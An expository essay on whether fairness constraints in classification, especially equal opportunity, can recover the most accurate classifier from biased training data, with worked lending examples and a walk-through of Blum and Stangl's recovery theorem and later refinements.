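# Can fairness constraints be justified by accuracy alone? The argument from corrupted training data

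## Training error, true error and what a fairness constraint does

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies how automated decisions treat different groups, such as racial groups or men and women. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are rules that take facts about a person and return a yes or no, such as whether to lend or hire. When a classifier treats groups unequally, a common remedy is a fairness constraint, which requires some statistic of its decisions to be equal across the groups. People usually impose these constraints for moral or legal reasons and expect them to reduce accuracy. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) argued that when the training data misrepresent one group, a constraint can make the classifier more accurate, so even a lender who cares only about accuracy might want one.

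The claim that a fairness constraint can improve accuracy is consistent with the one-line proof that restricting a choice cannot improve it. The proof is sound, but it concerns training error, while the lender ultimately cares about true error (both defined below).

### A bank and its applicants

Take a bank with 300 loan applicants, 200 from group A and 100 from group B. Each applicant either would repay (the positive label, y = 1) or would default (y = 0). The bank cannot observe this in advance. It has to go by features, written x, which here are the applicant's group and a credit file that is either strong or weak. The counts are illustrative:

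| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong file | 80 | 20 |
| Group A, weak file | 20 | 80 |
| Group B, strong file | 40 | 10 |
| Group B, weak file | 10 | 40 |

In this example, half of each group would repay. That share is the group's base rate, so the two groups have equal base rates here.

A classifier h gives every applicant a decision h(x), 1 for approve and 0 for refuse, and its error is the share of applicants for whom h(x) differs from y. Given the full table, we can find the most accurate classifier by counting which label is more common for each combination of features and predicting that label. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the minimum error rule. The result is the Bayes optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible on a given distribution with the available features. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy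 Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a threshold rule that predicts positive whenever the probability of a positive label, given the features, is at least 1/2. Here that probability is 0.8 for a strong file and 0.2 for a weak one, so the bank should approve strong files and refuse weak ones in both groups. This classifier still gets 60 of the 300 applicants wrong, an error of 20%, and the bank could only do better by learning more about its applicants.

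The 300 applicants with their correct labels represent the true distribution, the population on which accuracy ultimately matters. Instead of that table, a real bank has records of past loans, which come from some training distribution. It chooses a classifier by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which selects from a set H of candidates the one with the lowest average error on the records.

err_train(h) = (number of records with h(x) ≠ y) / (number of records)

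*Patterns, predictions, and actions* splits a classifier's true error, here its error on new applicants, into its training error on old records plus a remainder, the generalisation gap. If the records are independent draws from the population the bank will serve, then for any fixed classifier the gap tends to shrink as records accumulate. The textbook acknowledges that real sampling has many pitfalls but, as is common in learning theory, sets most of them aside to study what remains difficult with an unbiased sample. Blum and Stangl drop the assumption that the sample is unbiased. They also suppose that the bank has unlimited records, so any problem that arises in their model comes from misleading records rather than too few.

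### Three fairness criteria

Two more rates are needed. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the classifier approves, and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. The three criteria that matter most for this debate are:

- Demographic parity, equal rates of approval: P(h = 1 | A) = P(h = 1 | B).
- Equal opportunity, equal true positive rates: P(h = 1 | y = 1, A) = P(h = 1 | y = 1, B).
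- Equalized odds, which adds equal false positive rates to equal opportunity: P(h = 1 | y = 0, A) = P(h = 1 | y = 0, B).

The next table compares three ways of deciding on group B while keeping the bank's rule for group A fixed. For the last two, the bank would need more detailed information than whether a file is strong or weak, or would have to make some decisions at random.

| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | All approved | Criteria met |
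|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong files approved | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 | (comparison group) |
| Group B, same rule | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 | all three |
| Group B, fewer defaulters approved | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 of 100 | equal opportunity only |
| Group B, more mistakes of both kinds | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50 of 100 | demographic parity only |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. For the bank, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. It places no requirement on how the bank treats people who would default. The last row of the table shows one of their complaints about demographic parity, that it can be satisfied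 even though the bank picks its borrowers in group B less carefully, turning away more people who would have repaid and lending to more who will not. Their other complaint is that demographic parity can rule out a perfectly accurate classifier. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a perfect classifier would approve 60% and 40%, which would violate demographic parity. A perfect classifier always satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds.

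When groups have equal base rates, any classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity. This is because a group's approval rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus one minus its base rate times its false positive rate. Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates, and they acknowledge that this will not be realistic everywhere.

Each of these formulas is a probability, and its value depends on the distribution it is taken over. Equal opportunity refers to people with y = 1, but if the labels in the records are wrong, the bank can only equalise approval among people *recorded* as repaying. Blum and Stangl accept this limitation. In their model, the learner checks the constraint on the same biased data it trains on, because it has no other data.

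### Why a constraint cannot improve the fit

The bank has four kinds of applicant and two possible decisions for each, which makes 16 classifiers. H is the set of all 16, and F is the subset that satisfies equal opportunity. Within either group, approving nobody gives a true positive rate of 0%, approving only weak files gives 20%, approving only strong files gives 80%, and approving everyone gives 100%. The rates match only if the bank follows the same rule in both groups, so F has four members. If the bank imposes equal opportunity, it discards the other twelve classifiers before it searches for one to use.

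Whatever the best member of F is, it is also a member of H. The search over H could have found it, and will return something else only if that something else has an error at least as low. Hence

min err(h) over F ≥ min err(h) over H.

The same inequality holds for any constraint, even a ban on using postcodes or a rule chosen at random. Tightening the constraint shrinks F further, so tighter constraints never improve the best fair classifier, as *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) states. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, define the price of fairness as the lowest error within F minus the lowest error within H, with both errors measured on the population the classifier will serve. By the inequality, this difference is never negative, but it can be zero. It is zero on the bank's true counts, because the Bayes optimal classifier treats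 strong files the same in both groups, and weak files likewise, so it already belongs to F.

This reasoning has shaped research on fair machine learning. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessment, researchers often maximise accuracy subject to a fairness constraint, and this framing presumes a trade-off except in unrealistic cases such as a perfectly accurate model. The paper also notes newer work in which the trade-off sometimes does not appear.

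### Where the inference breaks

The inequality has the same error function on both sides. If the bank minimises training error, the inequality implies only that the constrained classifier will fit the records no better than the unconstrained one. To conclude that it will also do no better on real applicants, we must assume that a classifier with lower training error has lower true error. That assumption is reasonable when the bank has enough sound records, but it can be false when the records are corrupted.

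Suppose the loan officers who compiled the records wrongly marked half of group B's repayers as defaulters, whether their files were strong or weak, and that the records otherwise match the population. The records then show 20 repayers and 30 defaulters among group B's 50 strong files, and 5 repayers and 45 defaulters among its 50 weak files. Defaulters appear to be the majority in both categories, so ERM refuses everyone in group B while still approving strong files in group A.

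Equal opportunity excludes that classifier because it approves 80% of recorded repayers in group A and none in group B. The constraint allows approving strong files in both groups, because 20 of group B's 25 recorded repayers have strong files, which is also 80%. This second classifier has the lowest training error of the four in F.

| | Errors on the 300 records | Errors on the 300 applicants, correctly labelled |
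|---|---|---|
| ERM: strong files in A, nobody in B | 65 | 90 |
| ERM with equal opportunity: strong files in both groups | 75 | 60 |

The constraint raises the training error from 65 to 75, as the subset argument requires, but it also lowers the true error from 90 to 60.

The inequality still holds on the true distribution, where no classifier, fair or otherwise, makes fewer than 60 errors. The constraint improves only on the classifier that ERM would have picked from the bad records. The gain also depends on how bad those records are. If the officers had mislabelled fewer than three in eight of group B's repayers, most applicants with strong files would still have been recorded as repayers, ERM would have found the right classifier on its own, and equal opportunity would have changed nothing.

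A bank that set aside some of its own records for testing would see an error rate of about 25% with the constraint and 22% without it, and would conclude that the constraint made its model less accurate. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) criticizes researchers who cite biased labels as a reason for building fair models and then score the models against the same labels.

The officers' mistakes are a case of label bias, the systematic mislabelling of one group's members. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, give a real example from American lending, where redlining meant that lenders marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters. They point out that the mislabelling has the same effect on a trained model whether or not anyone intended it. Training data can also suffer from under-representation bias,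 in which some of a group's examples go missing at a rate that depends on their label. This happens when successful borrowers from group B take their business elsewhere and drop out of the bank's files. In subpopulation shift, each group's own data are sound, but the groups appear in the wrong proportions. Asiaee and Aryan describe a medical risk model whose training data come from academic hospitals, where a minority makes up 10% of patients, compared with 30% of the region the model will serve.

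### The thesis and its rivals

Blum and Stangl accept the subset argument that adding a constraint to an optimisation problem typically gives a worse solution. But when the objective itself is skewed, they write, "such constraints might actually help prevent the optimizer from being led astray". They ask only whether constrained training on corrupted data yields the classifier that is best on the true distribution, which they call recovery, and not whether the fairness criteria are desirable in themselves. For equal opportunity, they prove that it does under stated conditions on the data and the bias. A constraint might also improve accuracy by acting as a regulariser, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting the accidents of a small sample, but their assumption of unlimited data excludes this separate mechanism.

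Researchers who accept the arithmetic disagree about whether a constraint is the right remedy. Blum and Stangl hold that it can recover the truth, and Wick and colleagues expect fairness and accuracy to rise together when qualification does not differ between groups. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, would instead change the objective, giving some training examples more weight so that the data reflect the unbiased labels. Asiaee and Aryan would correct the group proportions before asking how much accuracy a constraint sacrifices. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, hold that there is a real loss, and that its size depends on how closely the prediction target is aligned with group membership. Sharma and colleagues also treat the trade-off as inherent and try to estimate its theoretical limit. This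 is compatible with Blum and Stangl's thesis, because a trade-off calculated between the best classifiers on one distribution does not determine what happens when the training data come from another. Cooper and Abrams object to the terms of the discussion. They argue that accuracy in practice means agreement with recorded labels, and that talk of the "cost of fairness" puts the burden of justification on fairness alone. An example in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* suggests that accuracy may be too narrow a ground even when the labels are correct. An employer that perfectly forecasts the hours each applicant will work over the next five years, and hires everyone above a threshold, makes no errors but still systematically disadvantages people who are likely to take the parental leave it offers.

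## How equal opportunity can recover the best classifier from biased data

In the bank example above, the same rule, approve strong files and refuse weak ones, was best for both groups. The bank could therefore have discarded group B's records, learned the rule from group A and applied it to everyone. Blum and Stangl set that case aside because corrupted data do no lasting harm in it. Their theorem covers the harder case, where the two groups may need different rules and the only evidence about group B's rule is group B's corrupted records.

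### The model

Group B makes up a share r of the population and group A the remaining 1 − r. Each group has its own Bayes optimal classifier, and h* denotes the pair. Classifiers may use group membership, or may have enough other information to infer it. Within each group, h* approves the people in a positive region and refuses those in a negative region. The features that put someone in the positive region may be quite different in the two groups, but h* approves the same share p of each group.

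A person's true label differs from the decision of h* with probability η, which is below 1/2. Mathematically this is random classification noise, a standard model of wrong labels in learning theory, but in Blum and Stangl's model the labels at this stage are all correct, and η measures how much the available features leave unexplained. For the bank, η was 0.2, the error rate of its best possible rule. Blum and Stangl assume that η is the same in every part of both groups. Since p is also the same for both groups, their base rates, p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η, are equal.

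Group B's data are then corrupted in two steps, while group A's data are left intact. First, each true positive stays in the data with probability β_POS and each true negative with probability β_NEG, and the rest are dropped. Second, each remaining positive is relabeled as negative with probability ν. The bank example fits this scheme, as does a second example later in this section.

| Symbol | Meaning | Bank | Second example |
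|---|---|---|---|
| r | group B's share of the population | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| p | share of each group in the positive region | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| η | error rate of the best classifier | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| β_POS | chance that a group B positive stays in the data | 1 | 1/3 |
| β_NEG | chance that a group B negative stays in the data | 1 | 1 |
| ν | chance that a surviving group B positive becomes a recorded negative | 1/2 | 0 |

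The proof depends on the assumption that, within group B, the chance that a repayer is missing from the data or mislabeled is the same whatever their credit file looks like. This assumption is easy to overlook because it has no symbol.

When do such records mislead ERM? In group B's positive region, recorded positives occur in proportion to (1 − η)β_POS(1 − ν), and recorded negatives in proportion to ηβ_NEG + (1 − η)β_POSν. The second quantity has two parts because it mixes genuine negatives with mislabelled positives. Unconstrained ERM goes with the majority, so it approves the region only if

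(1 − η)β_POS(1 − 2ν) > ηβ_NEG.

Once corruption makes negatives the majority in the region that the correct rule labels positive, the learned rule for group B switches from the correct one to rejecting everyone. If examples are only missing, and none are mislabeled, this can happen only when η is above zero. Deleting positives raises the share of negatives already in that region, and a perfect classifier's positive region has none.

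### The theorem

Theorem 4.1 in the 2019 version of the paper, which is Theorem 3 in the version published in 2020, rests on two inequalities:

(1) (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_POS(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_NEG] > 0

(2) (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_NEG − ηβ_POS(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If both hold, h* has the lowest error on the corrupted data among all classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on that data. A learner that minimizes error under this constraint therefore finds the classifier that is best on the true distribution, given enough corrupted data alone.

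Inequality (1) means that h* makes fewer errors on the corrupted data than a classifier that rejects everyone. The two classifiers disagree only about people in the positive regions, so h* makes fewer errors exactly when recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives there, counting both groups together. The first term is group A's surplus of positives. The bracket is group B's surplus, which is negative exactly when unconstrained ERM goes wrong, as shown above. Unconstrained ERM follows the majority label in each group separately, so group B's corrupted labels can mislead it. Equal opportunity ties the two decisions together, so group A's reliable labels can outweigh group B's corrupted ones.

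Inequality (2) is the condition for h* to also beat a classifier that approves everyone. It requires recorded negatives to outnumber recorded positives across both groups' negative regions combined. This matters mainly when the examples missing from group B are negatives, which makes the group look better in the data than it is. The share p appears in neither inequality because it multiplies both groups' terms equally and cancels.

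The conditions can hold even when the data are heavily corrupted. However bad group B's records are, the bracket in (1) cannot fall below −1, so both inequalities hold whenever (1 − r)(1 − 2η) is at least r. Blum and Stangl show that any η below 1/4 is enough if group B is at most a third of the population, and any η below 1/3 if it is at most a quarter, for every combination of missing and mislabelled examples short of losing all of them. When the only problem is missing positives, group B can be up to half the population as long as η is below 1/3. The bank falls within the first range. Equal opportunity would have led it to the right rule even if the loan officers had mislabelled 99% of group B's repayers, given enough records to measure approval rates among the remaining 1%.

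The theorem's two inequalities are also necessary. If the left side of (1) is negative, refusing everyone has the lowest error among the fair classifiers, and if the left side of (2) is negative, approving everyone does. Blum and Stangl note this in passing. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive the same inequalities by a different method and prove in a separate theorem that they are necessary as well as sufficient.

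### A worked example

Blum and Stangl illustrate missing data with a figure that uses p = 1/2, η = 1/3 and β_POS = 1/3, so two thirds of group B's positives are missing from the data. If we also assume that group B makes up r = 1/4 of the population, then a population of 720 has 540 people in group A and 180 in group B.

| | True positives | True negatives | Positives in the records | Negatives in the records |
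|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive region | 180 | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Group A, negative region | 90 | 180 | 90 | 180 |
| Group B, positive region | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Group B, negative region | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60 |

"True positives" here means people whose correct label is positive. The records cover 660 people, because 60 members of group B are missing. In group B's positive region, the number of positives has fallen from 60 to 20 while the number of negatives is still 30, so positives are now a minority. Unconstrained ERM therefore rejects everyone in group B, though it still finds the correct rule for group A.

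| | Errors on the 660 records | Training accuracy | Errors on the 720 people | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained ERM | 180 + 30 = 210 | 68.2% | 180 + 90 = 270 | 62.5% |
| h* | 180 + 40 = 220 | 66.7% | 180 + 60 = 240 | 66.7% |
| Refuse everyone | 270 + 30 = 300 | 54.5% | 270 + 90 = 360 | 50.0% |
| Approve everyone | 270 + 90 = 360 | 45.5% | 270 + 90 = 360 | 50.0% |

In each sum, the first number is the errors in group A and the second is the errors in group B. The unconstrained classifier approves 180 of group A's 270 recorded positives and none of group B's 30, so it violates equal opportunity. The classifier h* approves two thirds of recorded positives in both groups, 180 of 270 and 20 of 30. It makes ten more errors than the unconstrained classifier on the records, but thirty fewer on the population.

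The inequalities give the same result. The left side of (1) is (3/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(2/9 − 3/9) = 1/4 − 1/36 = 2/9, and the left side of (2) is (3/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(6/9 − 1/9) = 7/18. The two positive regions together contain 200 recorded positives and 120 recorded negatives, so their combined majority label is positive, although the majority label in group B's region alone is negative.

Equal opportunity recovers h* only if group A is large enough. With the other numbers fixed, (1) becomes (1 − r)/3 − r/9 > 0, which holds only when r < 3/4. If group A has 60 people and group B has 180, group A's positive region holds 20 positives and 10 negatives. The two groups' positive regions together hold 40 of each, so h* ties with refusing everyone. When r is above 3/4, the constraint does harm because group B's corrupted data also changes the decisions about group A. At r = 4/5, unconstrained ERM would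 still treat group A correctly and reach a true accuracy of 53.3%, while ERM with equal opportunity would refuse the whole population and get 50%.

### How the proof goes

The proof must first show that the equal opportunity constraint does not rule out h*. On the true distribution, h* satisfies the constraint because its true positive rate is p(1 − η) / [p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η] in both groups, which share the same p and η. The corrupted data has fewer recorded positives for group B, but the remaining ones are a random sample of the originals. The numerator and denominator of group B's rate are therefore both multiplied by β_POS(1 − ν), and the rate is unchanged. In the example, h* approved 60 of 90 positives before the losses and 20 of 30 after them.

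That argument applies to every classifier, not just h*. Sharma and Deshpande show that this kind of corruption leaves every classifier's true positive rate unchanged, so the same classifiers satisfy equal opportunity on the corrupted data as on the true distribution. A learner with only corrupted data can therefore check the constraint correctly, although the error it measures for each classifier will still be wrong.

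The next step cuts down the competition. A rival classifier can depart from h* within a group in two ways: by refusing some people in the positive region, who make up a share s of the group, and by approving some people in the negative region, who make up a share t. Its true positive rate is then proportional to

(p − s)(1 − η) + tη.

Suppose a rival classifier departs from the best classifier in both ways. We can partly undo both departures at once, lowering t by a small amount Δ and s by Δη/(1 − η), without changing the true positive rate. This must reduce errors on the recorded labels. Recorded positives and mislabelled positives are both random samples of the true positives, so fixing the true positive rate also fixes how many recorded positives the classifier misses and how many mislabelled positives it approves. Only the number of genuine negatives it approves can change, and that number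 falls because the negative region contains a higher proportion of them. For group B, errors fall by Δβ_NEG(1 − 2η)/(1 − η), which does not depend on β_POS or ν.

In the worked example, a rival classifier might refuse 15 people from group B's positive region and approve 30 from its negative region. On the true counts, it loses 10 positives and gains 10, so its true positive rate equals that of h*. But it also approves 20 extra negatives and refuses only 5 that h* would have approved. Reversing both changes therefore removes 15 errors from the records.

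We can continue until at most one kind of departure remains in each group. Equal opportunity requires tη − s(1 − η) to be the same in both groups. Since at most one of s and t is above zero in each group, a positive value must come from t and a negative value from s. The two groups must therefore depart from h* in the same direction and by the same share. A fair rival that is too harsh on group B must be equally harsh on group A, where the records are sound and the harshness shows up as errors.

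The remaining rivals either refuse too many people, by a share s of each group, or approve too many, by a share t. Within each family, the number of errors on the records changes linearly with that share. In the example, it rises from 220 when s is 0 to 260 when s is 1/4 and 300 when s is 1/2, where the classifier refuses everyone. A straight line is lowest at one of its ends, so the classifier with the fewest errors must be h*, the one that refuses everyone or the one that approves everyone. Inequalities (1) and (2) compare h* with the other two.

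The published version adds a small repair to this argument. The intermediate classifiers in the second step may lie outside H, the set from which the learner chooses. This does not affect recovery, because they are used only for comparison and h* itself belongs to H.

### Two ways to fail, and which constraints avoid them

A constrained learner trained only on corrupted data can miss h* for two reasons. Either h* violates the constraint on that data, or h* satisfies it but another classifier that also satisfies it has a lower error on the same data. For equal opportunity, the argument about random losses rules out the first failure, and the two inequalities rule out the second.

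Blum and Stangl apply the same test to other interventions. The table gives their conclusions, except in the demographic parity row, where one of their claims needs correcting. Reweighting here means giving extra weight to group B's recorded positives.

| | Group B positives missing | Group B positives mislabelled | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | recovers if (1) and (2) hold | recovers if (1) and (2) hold | recovers if (1) and (2) hold |
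| Equalized odds | recovers on the same condition | fails | fails |
| Reweighting | recovers | recovers | can fail |
| Demographic parity | fails | fails, according to Blum and Stangl, but see below | fails in general |

If group B's positives only go missing, its negatives don't change. Every classifier therefore keeps its false positive rate too, and h* still satisfies equalized odds. Since h* was the best classifier satisfying equal opportunity, it is also the best of the smaller set satisfying equalized odds.

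Mislabelling breaks this because group B's recorded negatives now include mislabelled positives, whom a good classifier tends to approve, and each such approval counts as a false positive. The bank's records list 75 defaulters in group B, but 25 of them are repayers whom the loan officers wrongly recorded as defaulters. The best rule, which approves strong files, approves 30 of these 75, an apparent false positive rate of 40%, compared with 20% (20 of 100) in group A. The officers' harshness therefore makes the best rule look too lenient towards group B, and equalized odds excludes it. Of the bank's 16 possible rules, only approving everyone and refusing everyone satisfy equalized odds on these records. ERM would select refusing everyone, which produces 150 errors on the 300 applicants, compared with 90 under no constraint and 60 under equal opportunity.

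A constraint that fails to recover h* can still reduce errors, though. If the bank may make some decisions at random, it can satisfy equalized odds by approving strong files in group B and deliberately approving more of group A's defaulters, until group A's false positive rate is also 40%. That classifier makes 80 errors on the applicants, compared with 60 for equal opportunity and 90 for unconstrained ERM. The table's verdicts concern only exact recovery, so "fails" does not rule out some improvement.

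The published version also tests calibration, which the 2019 version does not cover. A yes-or-no classifier is calibrated if the proportion of positives among the people it approves is the same in both groups, and likewise among the people it refuses. Calibration performs worst of all the fairness criteria when data are missing, though it has a better reputation than most and people have used it to defend risk scores. Deletion lowers the proportion of recorded positives everywhere in group B, so h* never satisfies the constraint, and requiring calibration can make the result worse even when plain ERM would have found h*. In the example with 720 people, half of group A's records are positive, so at least one of its two categories must be at least half positive. No part of group B's records is more than 40% positive, so no category with members from both groups can match. The only calibrated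 classifiers put all of group A in one category and all of group B in the other. Of these, ERM would choose the one that approves all of group A and refuses all of group B. Its true accuracy is 50%, compared with 62.5% without any constraint.

### Demographic parity under label bias

Blum and Stangl leave demographic parity out of their table because, they say, it cannot recover h* in these models even when η is zero. They are right about missing data. When positives are removed from group B, a larger share of its remaining members fall in the negative region. In the example with 720 people, h* approves 270 of group A's 540 records (50%) but only 50 of group B's 120 (41.7%). Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, so it excludes h*.

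They also say, in both versions of the paper, that demographic parity has similar limitations when the only problem is mislabelling. This does not follow from the model, and it appears to be a mistake. Mislabelling removes nobody from the data, and the share of a group that a classifier approves does not depend on anyone's label. So if h* approves half of each group in the population, it approves half of each group in the mislabelled records. This holds in the bank's corrupted records, where 100 of the 200 files in group A are strong, as are 50 of the 100 in group B. Six of the bank's 16 rules satisfy parity on those records, and of those six, the correct rule makes the fewest errors on them, 75.

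Passing the check removes only the first kind of failure, but the rest of the proof carries over as well. We can repeat it with the approval rate in place of the true positive rate, undoing both kinds of departure from h* by equal amounts. The errors on the records fall, because even after mislabelling the positive region has a higher proportion of recorded positives than the negative region. The same three candidates remain, and so do the same inequalities. When β_POS and β_NEG are both 1, inequality (2) always holds and inequality (1) simplifies to

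1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η).

At η = 0 this is true for any group B that makes up half the population or less.

Two later papers support this reading. Sharma and Deshpande derive two conditions for recovery under demographic parity, which reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity when no data are missing. (Their theorem also covers missing data, but that part is unsafe to rely on because the proof treats group B's approval rates as unaffected by the bias.) In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) study a firm that accepts everyone who scores above their group's threshold. In the firm's training data, some qualified members of the disadvantaged group are labelled as unqualified. They prove that a rule trained on such data to satisfy demographic parity or equal true positive rates still satisfies the same criterion on correctly labelled data. A rule trained to equalise false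 positive rates does not, which matches the failure of equalized odds.

The correction doesn't affect the main theorem, but it changes the practical advice. If a bank believes that its only problem is mislabelled repayers, then in this model it has no accuracy-based reason to prefer equal opportunity to demographic parity. Equal opportunity has an advantage when examples may also be missing, or when the bank does not know which kind of bias it faces. To use it, the learner doesn't need to estimate β_POS, β_NEG or ν, but does have to assume that the bias is of this general type. In the 2019 version, Blum and Stangl conclude that the choice of intervention should depend on a diagnosis of the problem, since two criteria as similar as equal opportunity and equalized odds behave so differently.

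### What the model takes for granted

Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data and do not consider how to solve the constrained problem efficiently. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) measured how much data the result needs in one simple setting. They generated synthetic data with three features, r = 0.2 and η = 0.4, deleted varying shares of group B's positives, and trained logistic regression with and without an equalized odds constraint. They omit a term from the theorem's inequality, but their settings satisfy the correct version, so in theory the constrained model should agree with h* on every test case. Averaged over 50 runs and all levels of deletion, the constrained model agreed with h* on 83.7% of test cases after training on 300 examples, 94.2% after 3,000 and 98.2% after 30,000. With 300 examples and 90% of group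 B's positives deleted, agreement within group B was about 64%.

Even with 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model came closer to h* when 20% or fewer of group B's positives were missing. The theory suggests that this is because, at η = 0.4 and with unlimited data, ERM picks the wrong classifier only when more than a third of the positives are missing. Below that level, the constraint has nothing to correct, and enforcing it on a small sample can only add errors. The theorem is most striking when nearly all of group B's positives are missing, but a real learner would then have the fewest recorded positives from which to estimate a true positive rate.

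The proof also assumes that the base rate p is the same in both groups, and it uses this assumption in its first step. If p differed, h* would generally have different true positive rates in the two groups even on perfect data, and equal opportunity would exclude it. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption for particular settings, such as crimes for which arrest rates differ sharply between groups although the groups offend at similar rates.

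The assumption about noise is the least realistic of the three, and in the 2019 version Blum and Stangl concede that their model of how labels and bias arise is stylised. Everyone in the model has a probability of either η or 1 − η of being positive. Sharma and Deshpande's method shows why the gap between those values matters. On corrupted data, the best fair classifier approves people whose true probability of being positive exceeds a threshold for their group. The right threshold is 1/2, but the corruption and the constraint together usually shift the learned thresholds away from it. If they stay between η and 1 − η, no decision changes, because nobody's probability lies in that range. Real applicants' probabilities do, so the same shift can change decisions about them. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, where scores vary continuously, training on mislabelled data under equal true positive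 rates preserves the fairness criterion. However, the thresholds for both groups are at least as high as they would be with correct labels, and the firm does no better, and typically worse.

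## How far the recovery result extends

In the proof above, everyone's probability of a positive label is either η or 1 − η, and the argument swaps people between approval and refusal. Sharma and Deshpande replaced the swaps with an argument about cut-offs. Their version shows more clearly what recovery depends on and extends the result to some less regular populations, though not to all those they claim.

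### What biased records do to a probability

Take members of group B whose files look alike, and let q be the share of them who would repay. Of every person in this set, on average, β_POS·q remains in the data as a repayer and β_NEG(1 − q) as a defaulter. The loan officers then record a share ν of the remaining repayers as defaulters. The share of these people's records that are positive is therefore

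q′ = (1 − ν)β_POS·q / [β_POS·q + β_NEG(1 − q)].

This is a linear fractional transformation, one linear expression in q divided by another. In the example with 720 people, where β_POS = 1/3, β_NEG = 1 and ν = 0, a true probability of 2/3 becomes (2/9)/(2/9 + 3/9) = 2/5. That matches the table, where 20 of the 50 records in group B's positive region were positive. A true probability of 3/4 becomes 1/2, so a learner that approves people whose recorded probability is at least 1/2 therefore approves only people whose true probability is at least 3/4. Nobody in that population reaches 3/4, which is why unconstrained ERM refused all of group B.

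The recorded probability is wrong, but it still rises whenever q does, so if one applicant in group B is more likely to repay than another, the records also make that applicant look more likely to repay. The bias moves the cut-off but doesn't change how applicants within the group are ranked.

Sharma and Deshpande show that two other kinds of bias have the same property. In the first, labels flip in both directions at rates that depend on the group. If ε₁ is the share of positives recorded as negative and ε₀ the share of negatives recorded as positive, then q′ = (1 − ε₁ − ε₀)q + ε₀, which preserves the order as long as ε₀ + ε₁ < 1. In the second, the proportion of repayers in the data changes, but the distribution of features among repayers and among defaulters stays the same. This is equivalent to under-representation bias, because its formula is the one for missing data with ν = 0.

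Preserving the order is not enough for recovery, because the best classifier must also satisfy the constraint on the biased data. Suppose the bank's officers had made the opposite mistake and recorded one in five of group B's defaulters as repayers. Group B would then have 60 recorded repayers: the 50 real ones, 2 defaulters with strong files and 8 with weak files. The correct rule, which approves only strong files, would approve 42 of the 60, or 70%, compared with 80% in group A, so equal opportunity would exclude it. The recovery theorem does not cover this case because it requires the recorded positives to be a random sample of the true ones, and here they include defaulters.

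### Two cut-offs on the true probability

The most accurate classifier under equal opportunity approves everyone above a cut-off set separately for each group. This is a standard result, which Sharma and colleagues use to study the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On biased data the cut-offs apply to the recorded probability, but we can convert them into cut-offs on the true probability because both probabilities rank the people in each group in the same order.

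To find them, Sharma and Deshpande attach a price λ to the constraint. The learner gains λ times group B's true positive rate and pays λ times group A's, and λ takes whatever value makes the two rates equal. Writing b for the shared base rate, the cut-offs are

group A: 1 / [2 − λ/((1 − r)b)]

group B: β_NEG / [β_NEG + β_POS(1 − 2ν) + λ/(rb)].

With r = 1/4 and b = 1/2, as in the example, a multiplier of zero on the fairness constraint gives the unconstrained cut-offs of 1/2 for group A and 3/4 for group B. A multiplier of 1/12 gives 9/16 and 1/2. Everyone's true probability is 1/3 or 2/3, so any pair of cut-offs between those values approves exactly the people whom h* approves. Every multiplier between 1/48 and 3/16 gives such a pair.

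The rest of the proof is checking where the cut-offs can fall. The two inequalities of the recovery theorem hold exactly when some Lagrange multiplier on the fairness constraint puts both cut-offs in the gap between η and 1 − η. They also rule out any multiplier that makes both cut-offs too strict or both too lenient. If one were too strict and the other too lenient, the groups' true positive rates would differ. The inequalities are therefore necessary as well as sufficient. If group B made up three quarters of the population in the example, group A's cut-off would need a multiplier below 1/16 and group B's a multiplier above 1/16, so no multiplier would work.

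### Less tidy populations

The argument requires only that nobody's probability of a positive label fall within some gap around 1/2, so people can differ in how uncertain their labels are. Sharma and Deshpande therefore extend the theorem to Massart noise, in which the chance that a label differs from the decision of h* can vary from person to person but never exceeds a limit below 1/2. If some applicants were 80% likely to repay and others 95%, the inequalities would use the worst case, η = 0.2.

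They assume that h* approves the same share of each group and that the base rates are equal, and conclude that h* satisfies equal opportunity. This does not follow when the noise varies. Suppose h* approves half of each group. In group A, approved applicants have an 80% chance of repaying and refused applicants have a 20% chance. In group B, the figures are 70% and 30%. Both base rates are 50%, but the true positive rates are 80% and 70%. The extension is sound if we also assume equal true positive rates, which held automatically in the original model.

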